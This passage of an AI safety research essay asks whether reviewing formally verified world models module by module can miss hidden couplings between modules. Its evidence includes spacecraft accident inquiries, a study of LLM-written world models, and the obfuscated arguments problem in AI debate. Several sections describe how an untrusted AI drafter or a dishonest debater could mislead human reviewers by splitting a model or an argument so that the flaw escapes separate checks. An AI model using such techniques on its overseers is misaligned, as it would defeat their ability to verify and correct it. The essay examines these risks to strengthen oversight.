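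seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system, enforced the boundary. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers wrote about 480,000 lines of proof that it behaves as specified. They also proved that it can keep partitions separate.

The red team got the complete source code, administrator rights inside the Linux partition, and six weeks. They couldn't break out of the partition or disrupt the vehicle. When they attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight, they destroyed the camera application, but everything critical to the flight kept working. The engineers set up a Boeing helicopter's software in a similar way, and the red team couldn't break out there either.

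This is strong evidence that a proof can make a boundary hold against an adversary inside one module. But in HACMS, trusted engineers chose the boundary, and the adversary couldn't change it. The kernel could also enforce the separation by blocking data between partitions. In a world model, a boundary is a claim that two parts of the world affect each other only in the declared ways, and that claim may be false. A kernel can't stop a heatwave from affecting both the grid and a hospital's generator, for example.

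Bugs in verified software tend to lie outside what was proved. Fisher and colleagues describe a researcher who tested C compilers, which translate programs into machine code, on randomly generated programs. He reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, testing had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

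### A cause that is missing from the model

The hospital example shows what can go wrong even with hardware, which is much easier to model than the weather. A sound rule allows multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 only with a proof that the two failures are independent. The drafter can supply that proof by having the mains module and the generator module each make their own random draws and share no variable. The failures are then independent in the model, and a checker will confirm this whether or not they are independent in the real hospital.

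Capucci and Myers's framework defines running two random modules side by side as multiplying their probabilities, so it treats them as independent. The framework can still represent the heatwave correctly if somebody adds a weather module and connects it to both supplies. Without that module, the proof that the risk is 0.0001 is still valid, but the hospital loses power 32 times as often as the proof implies.

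Some recent work states such assumptions openly. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) has a theorem that turns a certificate about where a system is safe into a bound on how long it will stay safe. The theorem assumes "physical soundness", meaning that every state labeled safe in the certificate is actually safe. Engineers have to establish that separately.

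*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for contracts that bind AI agents, calls for people to build and verify reusable modules for common operations, such as recording a payment before making it. One reason is that describing these operations afresh for every contract creates "repeated opportunities to omit an effect". Reuse should reduce omissions, but any that remain in a module would carry over to every contract that uses it. According to the proposal, combining modules may require additional arguments.

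A model doesn't have to mention every cause, however, if it leaves enough room for the effects. Dalrymple and colleagues make this precise with the idea of a *sound abstraction*, which they define by the condition

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Here f gives the probabilities of the next state in a detailed model, and g does the same in a simplified one. The relation a links each detailed state to the simplified states that describe it. The left side takes a step in the detailed model and then simplifies the result, while the right side simplifies first and then takes a step in the simplified model. The symbol ⪯ means roughly that the right side allows for everything on the left. A sound abstraction must therefore include every outcome that is possible in the detailed model, though it may also include impossible ones.

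Suppose the house loses 10 percent of the temperature difference every hour in still air and 12 percent in a strong wind. A model that allows any loss between 10 and 12 percent is a sound abstraction even if it leaves out wind, but a model that always uses 10 percent is not. Under the sound model, the house may need 4.32 kilowatt-hours an hour to stay at 18 °C on a freezing day, instead of 3.6, which leaves 1.68 for the hot-water tank instead of 2.4.

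Someone still has to know how wide to make the range. An expert who measured the house only on calm days would approve 10 percent. Capucci and Myers give a second rule that transfers a proof from a simplified model to a detailed one, if the simplification matches the detailed model step by step. But the detailed model also has to be right.

Dalrymple and colleagues' level 4 would avoid this by requiring a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. They expect the computation to be immensely complex, and they point out that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone don't determine. Physical laws also don't determine whether a hospital's generator stands in a hot, badly ventilated room.

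Below level 4, they ask that a world model include every effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. Human behaviour is very hard to predict, so a model could list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe under each one.

### Proofs that don't assume independence

The cautious approach for the hospital is the worst-case rule, which doesn't assume independence. It rests on the fact that two things can't both happen more often than either of them happens:

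P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

For the hospital this gives a bound of 0.01, so the checker correctly refuses the plan, and nobody has to think of heatwaves.

The same rule would refuse many safe plans. If a second hospital's two supplies really are independent, its true risk is 0.0001, a tenth of what the specification allows, but the rule again gives 0.01. Adding a third independent supply would cut the true risk to one in a million and leave the bound at 0.01. A plan would pass only if at least one supply failed with probability 0.001 or less. The bound would not reflect the benefit of combining supplies, although adding backups is one of the main ways engineers build reliable systems from less reliable parts.

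Dropping the assumption of independence changes the estimated risk much less when a system fails if *any* of its parts fails. The cautious estimate is then the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. For 20 parts that each fail with probability 0.0001, the sum is 0.002, while assuming independence would give 0.001998. A verifier can therefore drop the assumption almost everywhere with little effect on the estimate, and keep it only where the safety of the plan depends on a backup. Reviewers would have far fewer claims of independence to examine.

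Adding temperature to both interfaces wouldn't lower the cautious bound for the hospital. During a heatwave each supply fails with probability 0.4, so the probability that both fail could be as high as 0.4, and averaging over all weather gives 0.01 again. Getting the bound below 0.01 requires a claim about how the failures are related.

That claim can be weaker than independence. The probability that both supplies fail is the probability that the mains fails, 0.01, times the probability that the generator fails *given that the mains has failed*. To meet the limit of 0.001, the second probability has to be at most 0.1. Independence would make it 0.01, which is ten times lower than necessary. The claim also doesn't require anyone to list the possible shared causes.

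People can also test the claim. At the first hospital, the true probability that the generator fails during a mains failure is about 0.32, so records of 30 mains failures at similar hospitals would probably include nine or ten generator failures. If the records showed none, they would support the claim with about 95 percent confidence. One hospital would take centuries to collect that many cases, so this test works only for systems that have many others like them.

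Both the cautious rule and the weaker claim cover only the failures that the model includes. The hospital also needs a switch to change from the mains to the generator. If the switch burns out, the wards can lose power while both supplies are working. A model that omits the switch would put the bound too low, even though every step of the proof would still be valid.

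## What evidence shows that sound parts can make an unsound whole?

For decades, engineers have documented failures in which sound parts made an unsound whole. The most detailed accounts come from official accident inquiries, which record what each part did, what its specification required and why nobody noticed the problem in time. The evidence on AI-written world models is newer and more limited. In November 2026, researchers measured how often such models run correctly but misrepresent the situation they describe.

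### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998. The spacecraft used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel gradually built up momentum in the wheels, so the orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to remove that momentum. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path.

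According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required these figures in newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program gave them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software counted only 22 percent of each push. The navigators planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars when it arrived in September 1999. It came within about 57 kilometres, which was below the minimum survivable altitude of 80 kilometres.

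The accident is a weaker example of the boundary problem than the earlier house example, in which both modules matched the interface but meant different things by H. In the accident, the interface was right, but one program did not follow it. Anyone could have found the error by comparing that program's output with the specification, without looking at any other part of the system. The investigators found that the developers had not used the specification properly when they wrote and tested the program, and they saw no sign of an end-to-end test.

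Another mistake in the same project fits the argument better. The orbiter's solar panel was asymmetrical, so sunlight built up momentum in the wheels much faster than on the earlier, symmetrical spacecraft that the navigators used as a guide. Engineers planned to cancel the effect by flipping the orbiter every day, but later decided the flips were unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, which increased the cumulative effect of the error in units. The shape of the solar panel therefore affected navigation through the wheels and thrusters without the navigators knowing.

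The navigators had some warning. For the first four months, formatting errors made the files unusable, so they estimated the pushes themselves from emails announcing each firing. The files worked from April 1999, and within a week the numbers looked wrong. But the navigators could directly measure the spacecraft's motion only along the line to Earth, and most of each push went sideways. They had joined the project shortly before launch and had missed its main design reviews. Until long after launch, they didn't know that the orbiter was also calculating the pushes, in the right units, and sending the results to Earth. One of their three methods for estimating the path kept placing the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did, and nobody resolved the difference.

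In *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, an announcement from JPL, which managed the mission, NASA blamed the loss on its failure to detect the error rather than on the error itself.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine started on 4 June 1996. Its navigation unit was almost the same as the one that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to a function in that unit that served no purpose after lift-off.

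The function aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, engineers could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it to share software between the two rockets. While the function ran, it calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that can't hold anything above 32,767.

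Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number that depended on this speed became too large for the software in the rocket's inertial reference unit to convert. The unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any error of this type. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn that had not happened.

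Here the parts were much closer to being sound. The supplier followed its specification, and engineers tested the unit rigorously, in environmental conditions beyond those they expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it on the new rocket's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification. The specification also didn't mention the limits that came from how the programmers had written the software. So the unit's dependence on the rocket's horizontal speed was a hidden coupling, because nothing on its interface showed it.

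The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributes the accident to specification and design errors in the unit's software, but the same software was safe on Ariane 4, where the flight path kept the number below the limit. Whether a part is sound therefore depends on its surroundings, and reviewers can judge that only if somebody tells them what the surroundings will be.

Engineers had already examined the calculation that failed and found seven variables that might cause this type of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They believed that the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but gave no reason in the code. The board wrote that, in such a large body of documents, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". A drafter could deliberately hide an assumption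 in the same way.

A test of the whole system could also have exposed the problem. The project had planned to connect the real navigation units to its flight simulator, but decided in 1992 to use software imitations instead, which made the test weaker. One reason for the decision was that the units should count as fully qualified on their own.

The backup unit resembles the hospital's generator in the earlier example. It gave no protection against a fault in the shared software, which is the worst case the cautious rule for the hospital assumes.

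### Accidents in which the parts work

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built a theory of safety around such cases. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she examined both of these losses and three others. She found that in most cases the components did what their specifications required and their combined behaviour caused the disaster. *System safety* (2018), an essay on her work, explains that she calls this a component interaction accident to distinguish it from an accident in which something breaks.

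Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost a few months after the orbiter. Nobody knows for certain what happened, but the software probably mistook a false signal for a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Sensors in the lander's legs told the software when it had touched the ground, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the programmers made no allowance for it.

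*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aviation case that is even closer to the hospital. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Fans and valves should have carried the smoke out of the aircraft, but the battery fault that caused the smoke also shut down the unit that powered them.

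The handbook also contains a real version of the misunderstanding about H, which Bartley and Lingberg, two specialists on aircraft certification, first described. A computer that controls an aircraft's wing flaps sends other systems a signal called "flaps extended". It could mean that the flaps have left the retracted position, that they have reached the first extended setting, or that the pilot has moved the lever. The flaps may take 5 to 10 seconds to reach the first setting, and if the hydraulics fail, the lever can move while the flaps don't. Suppose the flap designers switch from one meaning to another to solve a problem of their own. The signal's name and format stay the same, so the interface document doesn't change and nobody consults the teams whose software relies on the signal.

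Leveson and Thomas list four conditions under which people can safely analyse parts one at a time and combine the results:

- Each part operates independently. The hospital's two power supplies don't, because a heatwave affects both.
- Each part behaves the same way when people examine it alone as it does in the whole. Ariane's navigation unit passed its tests alone and shut down in flight.
- No feedback loops or other indirect interactions affect the parts. The Mars orbiter's solar panel affected its path indirectly.
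- People can examine the interactions two parts at a time and combine what they find.

In their view, these conditions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines, and they still hold for some properties of modern ones. For example, an engineer can find an aircraft's weight by weighing its pieces. But safety depends on how the pieces interact. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that losses in which every part works as designed are becoming more common and more important as software makes systems more complex.

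Leveson's evidence shows that this failure happens even to competent, well-funded teams. It is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens, because investigators study systems that crashed and not the many rockets whose separately tested parts worked together. Investigators also know the outcome before they start, which can make a coupling look easier to spot than it was. Leveson developed a rival method of system-level hazard analysis, so she has a reason to stress what the older methods miss.

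### What a proof can add

Two recent papers on groups of AI agents prove that checking parts separately is not always enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal example with three capabilities, two of which together unlock the third. For instance, if one agent can create payments and another can approve them, they can send money together even though neither can do so alone.

The paper also proves that this can't occur in a model that links capabilities only in pairs. A chart with an arrow from each capability to whatever it makes possible by itself would have no arrow to "send money", because neither creating nor approving a payment is enough on its own. The condition about pairs can fail in this way, and a reviewer who checked every arrow would find nothing wrong.

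*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result, which an example with keys makes clear. Key 1 opens only safe 1, and key 2 opens only safe 2. Suppose a test examines people one at a time, and a pair is safe exactly when both people pass:

1. The holder of key 1 and the guard of safe 2 are a harmless pair, so the holder of key 1 must pass.
2. The holder of key 2 and the guard of safe 1 are also harmless, so the guard of safe 1 must pass.
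3. The test therefore approves the holder of key 1 together with the guard of safe 1, who can open the safe.

No test of individuals can give the right answer for every pair. A stricter test could prevent theft by failing everyone who holds a key, but it would also reject harmless pairs.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* goes further and concludes that an architecture that validates components individually and then combines them has no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully people design the components. That conclusion is too strong if the architecture also checks the combination, as the assume-guarantee rule does. A contract for the payment agent could assume that nothing that works with it can approve payments, and the second agent would then fail the check. The proofs rule out validation that ignores a part's surroundings, but they still allow modular review with good interfaces, which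 leaves open the question of who writes the interfaces.

### How well do reviewers find such faults?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of this. The right experiment would plant some faults inside modules and others between them, then compare how many of each kind reviewers find. Without it, there are no measurements to support the figures in the earlier invented example, where reviewers caught 90 percent of errors inside modules and 10 percent of those between them. The argument needs reviewers to catch a larger share of the errors inside modules, which is plausible, but the size of the difference is unknown.

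The closest evidence concerns single functions and short specifications. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports a small controlled study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code. They evaluated it correctly about 40 percent of the time on their own, and 84 percent of the time with a tool that asked them to approve or reject concrete examples of the code's behaviour. So people can be poor judges of AI-written work even when it is short enough to read in full.

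Lahiri also describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because it didn't require the result to include *every* common element. An automated check found the gap by changing correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the changed ones. In the same evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves.

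The experts approved two true statements and didn't notice that another was missing, as the hospital's reviewers did when they confirmed both failure rates. But the experts had everything they needed in front of them, in two lines. The example therefore shows that omissions are hard to see, but not that dividing a model into modules makes them harder to see. Still, hiding half of the relevant information is unlikely to make reviewers better at noticing omissions.

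Amster and Baker (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that the same thing can happen with a proof, because it can pass every machine check while proving something narrower than the author wanted. They assembled 3,234 pairs of plain-language requirements and formal statements to measure how well tools detect this mismatch. Their benchmark tests one pair at a time, so it doesn't test whether several correct statements leave a gap between them.

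### World models that language models wrote

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether valid AI-written world models are also faithful. A *valid* model runs and is internally consistent, and a *faithful* one also represents the intended situation.

The researchers wrote 44 scenarios: 10 toy problems, 9 simple games, 11 open-ended situations involving issues such as scarce resources or limits on authority, and 14 situations that depend on local culture. Five language models turned descriptions of these scenarios into mathematical games. Each game listed the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability that those actions lead from one state to another, and what each player observes afterwards.

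The main results cover 410 first attempts: 135 for the games, 135 for the open-ended situations and 140 for the cultural ones. These come from 32 of the 44 scenarios, because the researchers used the toy problems only to test the scoring and left out two situations to keep the comparison balanced.

A mechanical audit first checked whether each model was valid, for example whether its probabilities added up to one and whether play could reach every state. In the games, 134 of 135 models passed, as did 104 of 135 in the open-ended situations and 125 of 140 in the cultural ones. Every model from the two strongest systems passed in the open-ended situations.

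For each game, the researchers had also written a reference model. A program matched up players, states and actions that had different names, and compared the two models over the first three moves. It calculated *coverage*, the share of the reference's structure that the AI reproduced, and *precision*, the share of the AI's structure that the reference supports. It then combined them into a score called F1:

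F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

Suppose a reference has 20 elements and an AI-written model has 100, 16 of which match the reference. Coverage is 0.8 (16 of 20), precision is 0.16 (16 of 100) and F1 is about 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match.

Only 28 of the 134 valid game models matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 was 0.366 and the median was 0.178, so a typical model scored even worse than the mean suggests. The pattern of errors differed between the games and the open-ended situations:

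| Language model | Exact matches in games (of 27) | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Open-ended: coverage | Open-ended: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

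In the games, every language model had higher coverage than precision, which means that they invented structure more than they left it out. The clearest case is a bidding game whose reference has two possible bids. The instructions ruled out invented bids, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a valid model with four, and the model grew to 101 states. The extra bids change which strategies the players can use to coordinate, so even a planner that worked perfectly on this model would be solving a different game.

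In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models had high precision and low coverage, meaning that what they included was mostly right but they left a lot out. Depending on the scenario, the models contained on average between 30 and 77 percent of the players that the reference required. For modular review, omissions are more worrying than wrong additions, because a reviewer can see and question a strange extra bid, but a missing player has no module and appears on no interface.

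The language models also disagreed with each other. In the open-ended situations, average agreement between pairs of AI-written models ranged from 0.149 to 0.668 across the 11 scenarios, with a mean of about 0.42. Djaffal and colleagues compared valid models on one basic property, whether they involved chance, and found that 10 of 11 from Claude did but only 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol did. This matters for any plan that treats disagreement between two models as a warning, because models already disagree a lot when nobody has asked them to mislead anyone.

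An automated checklist tested whether each model included the expected content and avoided unsupported assumptions. All 135 game models passed, including those with the lowest F1 scores. A model can therefore contain every listed element and still connect them wrongly. Of the study's results, this one comes closest to showing that sound parts can make an unsound whole.

The cultural scenarios showed the same thing. When the researchers named the country in the description, the average checklist score fell by at most 0.019 for any language model, but structural agreement fell for four of the five, by up to 0.144. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence. With one location label, Llama wrote a model in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps, but with another it wrote one in which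 the complaint led through a chain of 16 states. The researchers have not yet established whether such changes amount to bias.

### How far these measurements go

The researchers made a small number of scenarios by hand, so the percentages describe this benchmark rather than AI-written world models in general. Humans have not yet reviewed whether the models capture the right meaning, so the checklist results are preliminary. In the games, the researchers disabled the language models' step-by-step reasoning, so those results probably understate what the same systems can do.

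The biggest difficulty is that a low F1 doesn't always mean a bad model. Two people could describe the same game correctly, one with a single state for "the auction is over" and the other with a separate state for each winner, and F1 would penalise the difference. In the toy problems, a hand-written model that passed every other check scored only 0.68, which Djaffal and colleagues attribute to finer branching. The choice of measure also matters, since a different method that compares collections of features gave the same game models average scores between 0.52 and 0.82, depending on which language model wrote them.

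All five language models did badly on the same games, and the researchers think this is most likely because those games allow several reasonable models. There were 28 exact matches out of 134, but some of the other 106 may also be reasonable models. Some differences are clearly errors, such as the forbidden bids, but the researchers don't report what proportion are. They also didn't test whether the differences would change a planner's decisions, which is what matters for safety.

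The study shows that passing mechanical checks and a checklist is weak evidence that a model is faithful. Its main limit for the argument about boundaries is that its world models had no separate modules and no reviewers assigned to them. If an AI divided the same model into modules, it could add errors at the boundaries, or the division could force it to state connections it would otherwise have left vague. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

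### Deliberately misleading boundaries

No published experiment seems to have tested the worry directly. Such a test would need an AI that chooses the modules, reviewers who check them separately, and some benefit to the AI if the reviewers approve an unfaithful model. The people involved in the spacecraft accidents wanted their spacecraft to work. The language models in the world-model study had nothing to gain from deception, and their errors look more like uncertainty than strategy. With identical prompts and the settings that should produce the least variation, only 4 of 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference in all three runs.

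*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned. This is related evidence that screening items separately can miss a harmful overall effect. World models are a different case, however, and an AI that could defeat one kind of check might not be able to defeat the other.

Selection could favour misleading models without anyone intending it, but only if the drafts differ and the check fails to tell good ones from bad. Both were true in the study of world models, where the same request produced different models on different runs and the mechanical audit passed nearly all of them. A developer who generated several drafts of a game and kept one that passed would learn almost nothing about which draft was faithful, and could choose for some other reason, such as which one the reviewers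 found easiest to read.

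## How far does the comparison with obfuscated arguments in debate hold?

In 2020, researchers studying debate as a way to supervise AI reported the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater could split a false claim into many smaller ones so that nobody could find the false one among them. Of the well-studied problems, this is the closest to the worry about module boundaries, although the two may differ in where the error is and who knows about it.

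### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Counting primes shows why that might be so. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Asked for details, the debater says there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater knows there are only four up to 10 and challenges the first count. The dishonest debater splits that count into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater challenges the second part, and the judge checks its five numbers and finds that only 7 is prime.

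For numbers up to a million, about 20 splits would narrow the dispute to a single number. The debaters follow one path through a large tree of claims, and the judge treats the result as evidence about the whole tree. But this works only if the honest debater knows which half is wrong at each split. Irving and colleagues proved their main theoretical result for debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always tell which half is wrong.

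*Iterated amplification* is a method related to debate, but without an opponent. Beth Barnes, who worked on both methods at OpenAI, described it in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. If you could copy yourself, you could answer a hard question by giving sub-questions to your copies, who could hand out sub-questions of their own. To choose a holiday, one copy might look up flights and another might check whether your passport is ready. Since nobody can copy people, developers would train a model to imitate a person answering small questions, then train a second model to imitate a person who can consult the first, and so on.

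### The problem that Barnes and Christiano found

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tried out debate in late 2019 with people in place of AI systems. The debaters understood physics better than the judges, and argued about short but tricky questions. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes.

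Ordinary debates failed because dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject, so researchers made debaters list their sub-claims and narrow the dispute to one of them. That helped, but in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the faulty step.

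Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Mathematicians can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N always leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 2,021 the remainder is 661, so 2,021 isn't prime, but the test doesn't give its factors, 43 and 47.

An honest debater could use such a test, and a proof that it is reliable, to show that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies:

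1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater supposedly can't say which without factoring the number. In the example as stated, however, the honest debater can identify a false claim by comparing X with the square root of the number, because the smaller factor is always below the square root and the larger one is always above it. The dishonest debater can prevent this by claiming instead that there is no prime factor up to X and none between X and the square root, which together would be enough to make the number prime. Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

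A false claim is harder to find when there are more claims to search. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later theoretical paper, gives an example in which the debater divides the range of possible factors of a number into many intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent can only check them one by one.

### One false claim in four

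Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can judge, so both give it a 50 percent chance of being true, and then claims both "A" and "A implies F". One of these claims must be false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false.

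The debater then splits both claims in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that nobody can judge:

- "A" becomes "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A".
- "A implies F" becomes "C implies (A implies F)" and "(C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)".

Each pair of claims would prove the claim it replaces. The ends of such a tree are its leaves, and exactly one of these four leaves is false:

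| Facts | The false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A is true, C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

If A, B and C are unrelated, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 leaves, each 99.9 percent likely to be true. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, and can make the argument without knowing.

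In ordinary language the method is looser. The debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater argues that this sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to "prove" almost anything.

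### Why the judge can't tell the difference

When a judge sees an obfuscated argument, one debater says it is probably sound and the other says it has a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest debater can also claim that a long honest argument has a flaw somewhere. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

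The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments that already had around 30 steps with less than half of the tree expanded. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even if each of 60 independent steps had a 99 percent chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 55 percent of the time.

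The researchers thought the factoring example probably wouldn't defeat a debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in a short proof are easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They worried more about the physics arguments, because those looked like ordinary reasoning. But Barnes told Filan that the researchers had made a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, and hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the trick works.

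Amplification has the same difficulty. In a comment under the 2020 post, Barnes explained that amplification's version of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions that are too hard for the model. For instance, to test whether a number is prime, a system might ask, for each of a thousand intervals, whether the number has a factor there. A model could answer "almost certainly not" every time, and the system would conclude that the number is prime. This can happen without any dishonesty. Barnes added that one can't always tell a good decomposition from an obfuscated one without expanding the whole tree.

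*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treated obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described the search for a solution as active research. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since designed rules that deal with the problem when small errors in the sub-claims can't overturn the conclusion.

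### True claims that mislead together

Two other problems in the same post got less attention than obfuscation but are closer to the worry about module boundaries. In the first, every claim is true but the argument is still misleading. A debater could say that the air bubble in the ice cube takes up space below the waterline and disappears when the ice melts, so the water level must fall. Both claims about the bubble may be true, but the level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and weighs the same after it melts.

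Under the early rules, the honest debater had to challenge one of the two claims, and would lose because both were true. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given the claims. The honest debater can choose to argue about that question instead.

The earlier write-up by Barnes and colleagues comes even closer to the argument about module boundaries, although it describes people debating physics. They noticed that dishonest debaters often began by "breaking down the problem in the wrong way", then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters also seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's framework, so the researchers had both debaters present their own arguments at the same time and let each object to the overall structure of the other's.

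### Answers that depend on each other

The other problem arises when the answer to one question affects the answer to another. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest debater's answer is wrong. The honest debater knows that A and B can't both be true, but not which is false, so they give each a probability of 50 percent. A judge who multiplies these probabilities gets a 25 percent chance that both are true, when the actual chance is zero.

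Barnes and Christiano's solution is to have debaters *condition* each answer on the earlier ones. The honest debater says that A has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that B has no chance *if A is true*. The calculation is then correct:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.5 × 0 = 0

The same formula would have exposed the hospital's hidden coupling if someone had known or measured how often the generator fails when the mains power fails.

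Conditioning everything would also undo much of the benefit of modules. In a model with 100 modules, the reviewer of the last one would have to consider what the other 99 might do.

### From debates to world models

Dalrymple's 2023 *A list of core AI safety problems* cites obfuscated arguments as one way a superintelligent AI could fool its supervisors. He proposes that people audit formal specifications instead of judging whether a plan looks good. Developers then wouldn't train the planning AI to please a human judge, which would remove the usual reason for it to learn to fool one.

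This is a good answer for the AI that makes the plans, but another AI may have written the world model, which people still have to judge. In the discussion below the list, a reply says that AI assistants that help write specifications should not be smarter than humans. This would help with world models too, but it is harder to count on now that the drafter is likely to be a general-purpose frontier model.

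The parts of a debate correspond to parts of module review roughly as follows:

| Debate | Module review |
|---|---|
| The answer that a debater defends | The claim that a plan meets the safety specification |
| Dishonest debater | Untrusted drafter |
| Judge | Reviewers |
| Sub-claims | Modules and what they guarantee |
| The step from the sub-claims to the answer | Interfaces and composition rule |
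| A dispute about one sub-claim | A separate review of every module |
| Honest opponent | Nobody, unless the developers add one |
| An argument about the implication | A check that correct modules make a correct whole |
| Conditional answers | Results for one module given what the others do |

Module review without an opponent is more like amplification than debate in one respect. Somebody splits the problem, others work on the pieces, and nobody gains by showing that the split was bad.

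### Is the error in a piece or between pieces?

An obfuscated argument contains a false step, whereas a model with a hidden coupling may consist entirely of correct modules.

Part of the difference is that a debater must claim both A and that A implies F, and the judge can examine either claim. A world model depends on similar claims about which modules affect each other, but the drafter may leave them unstated. If reviewers require the drafter to state whether each pair of modules affect each other, a hidden coupling makes one of those statements false.

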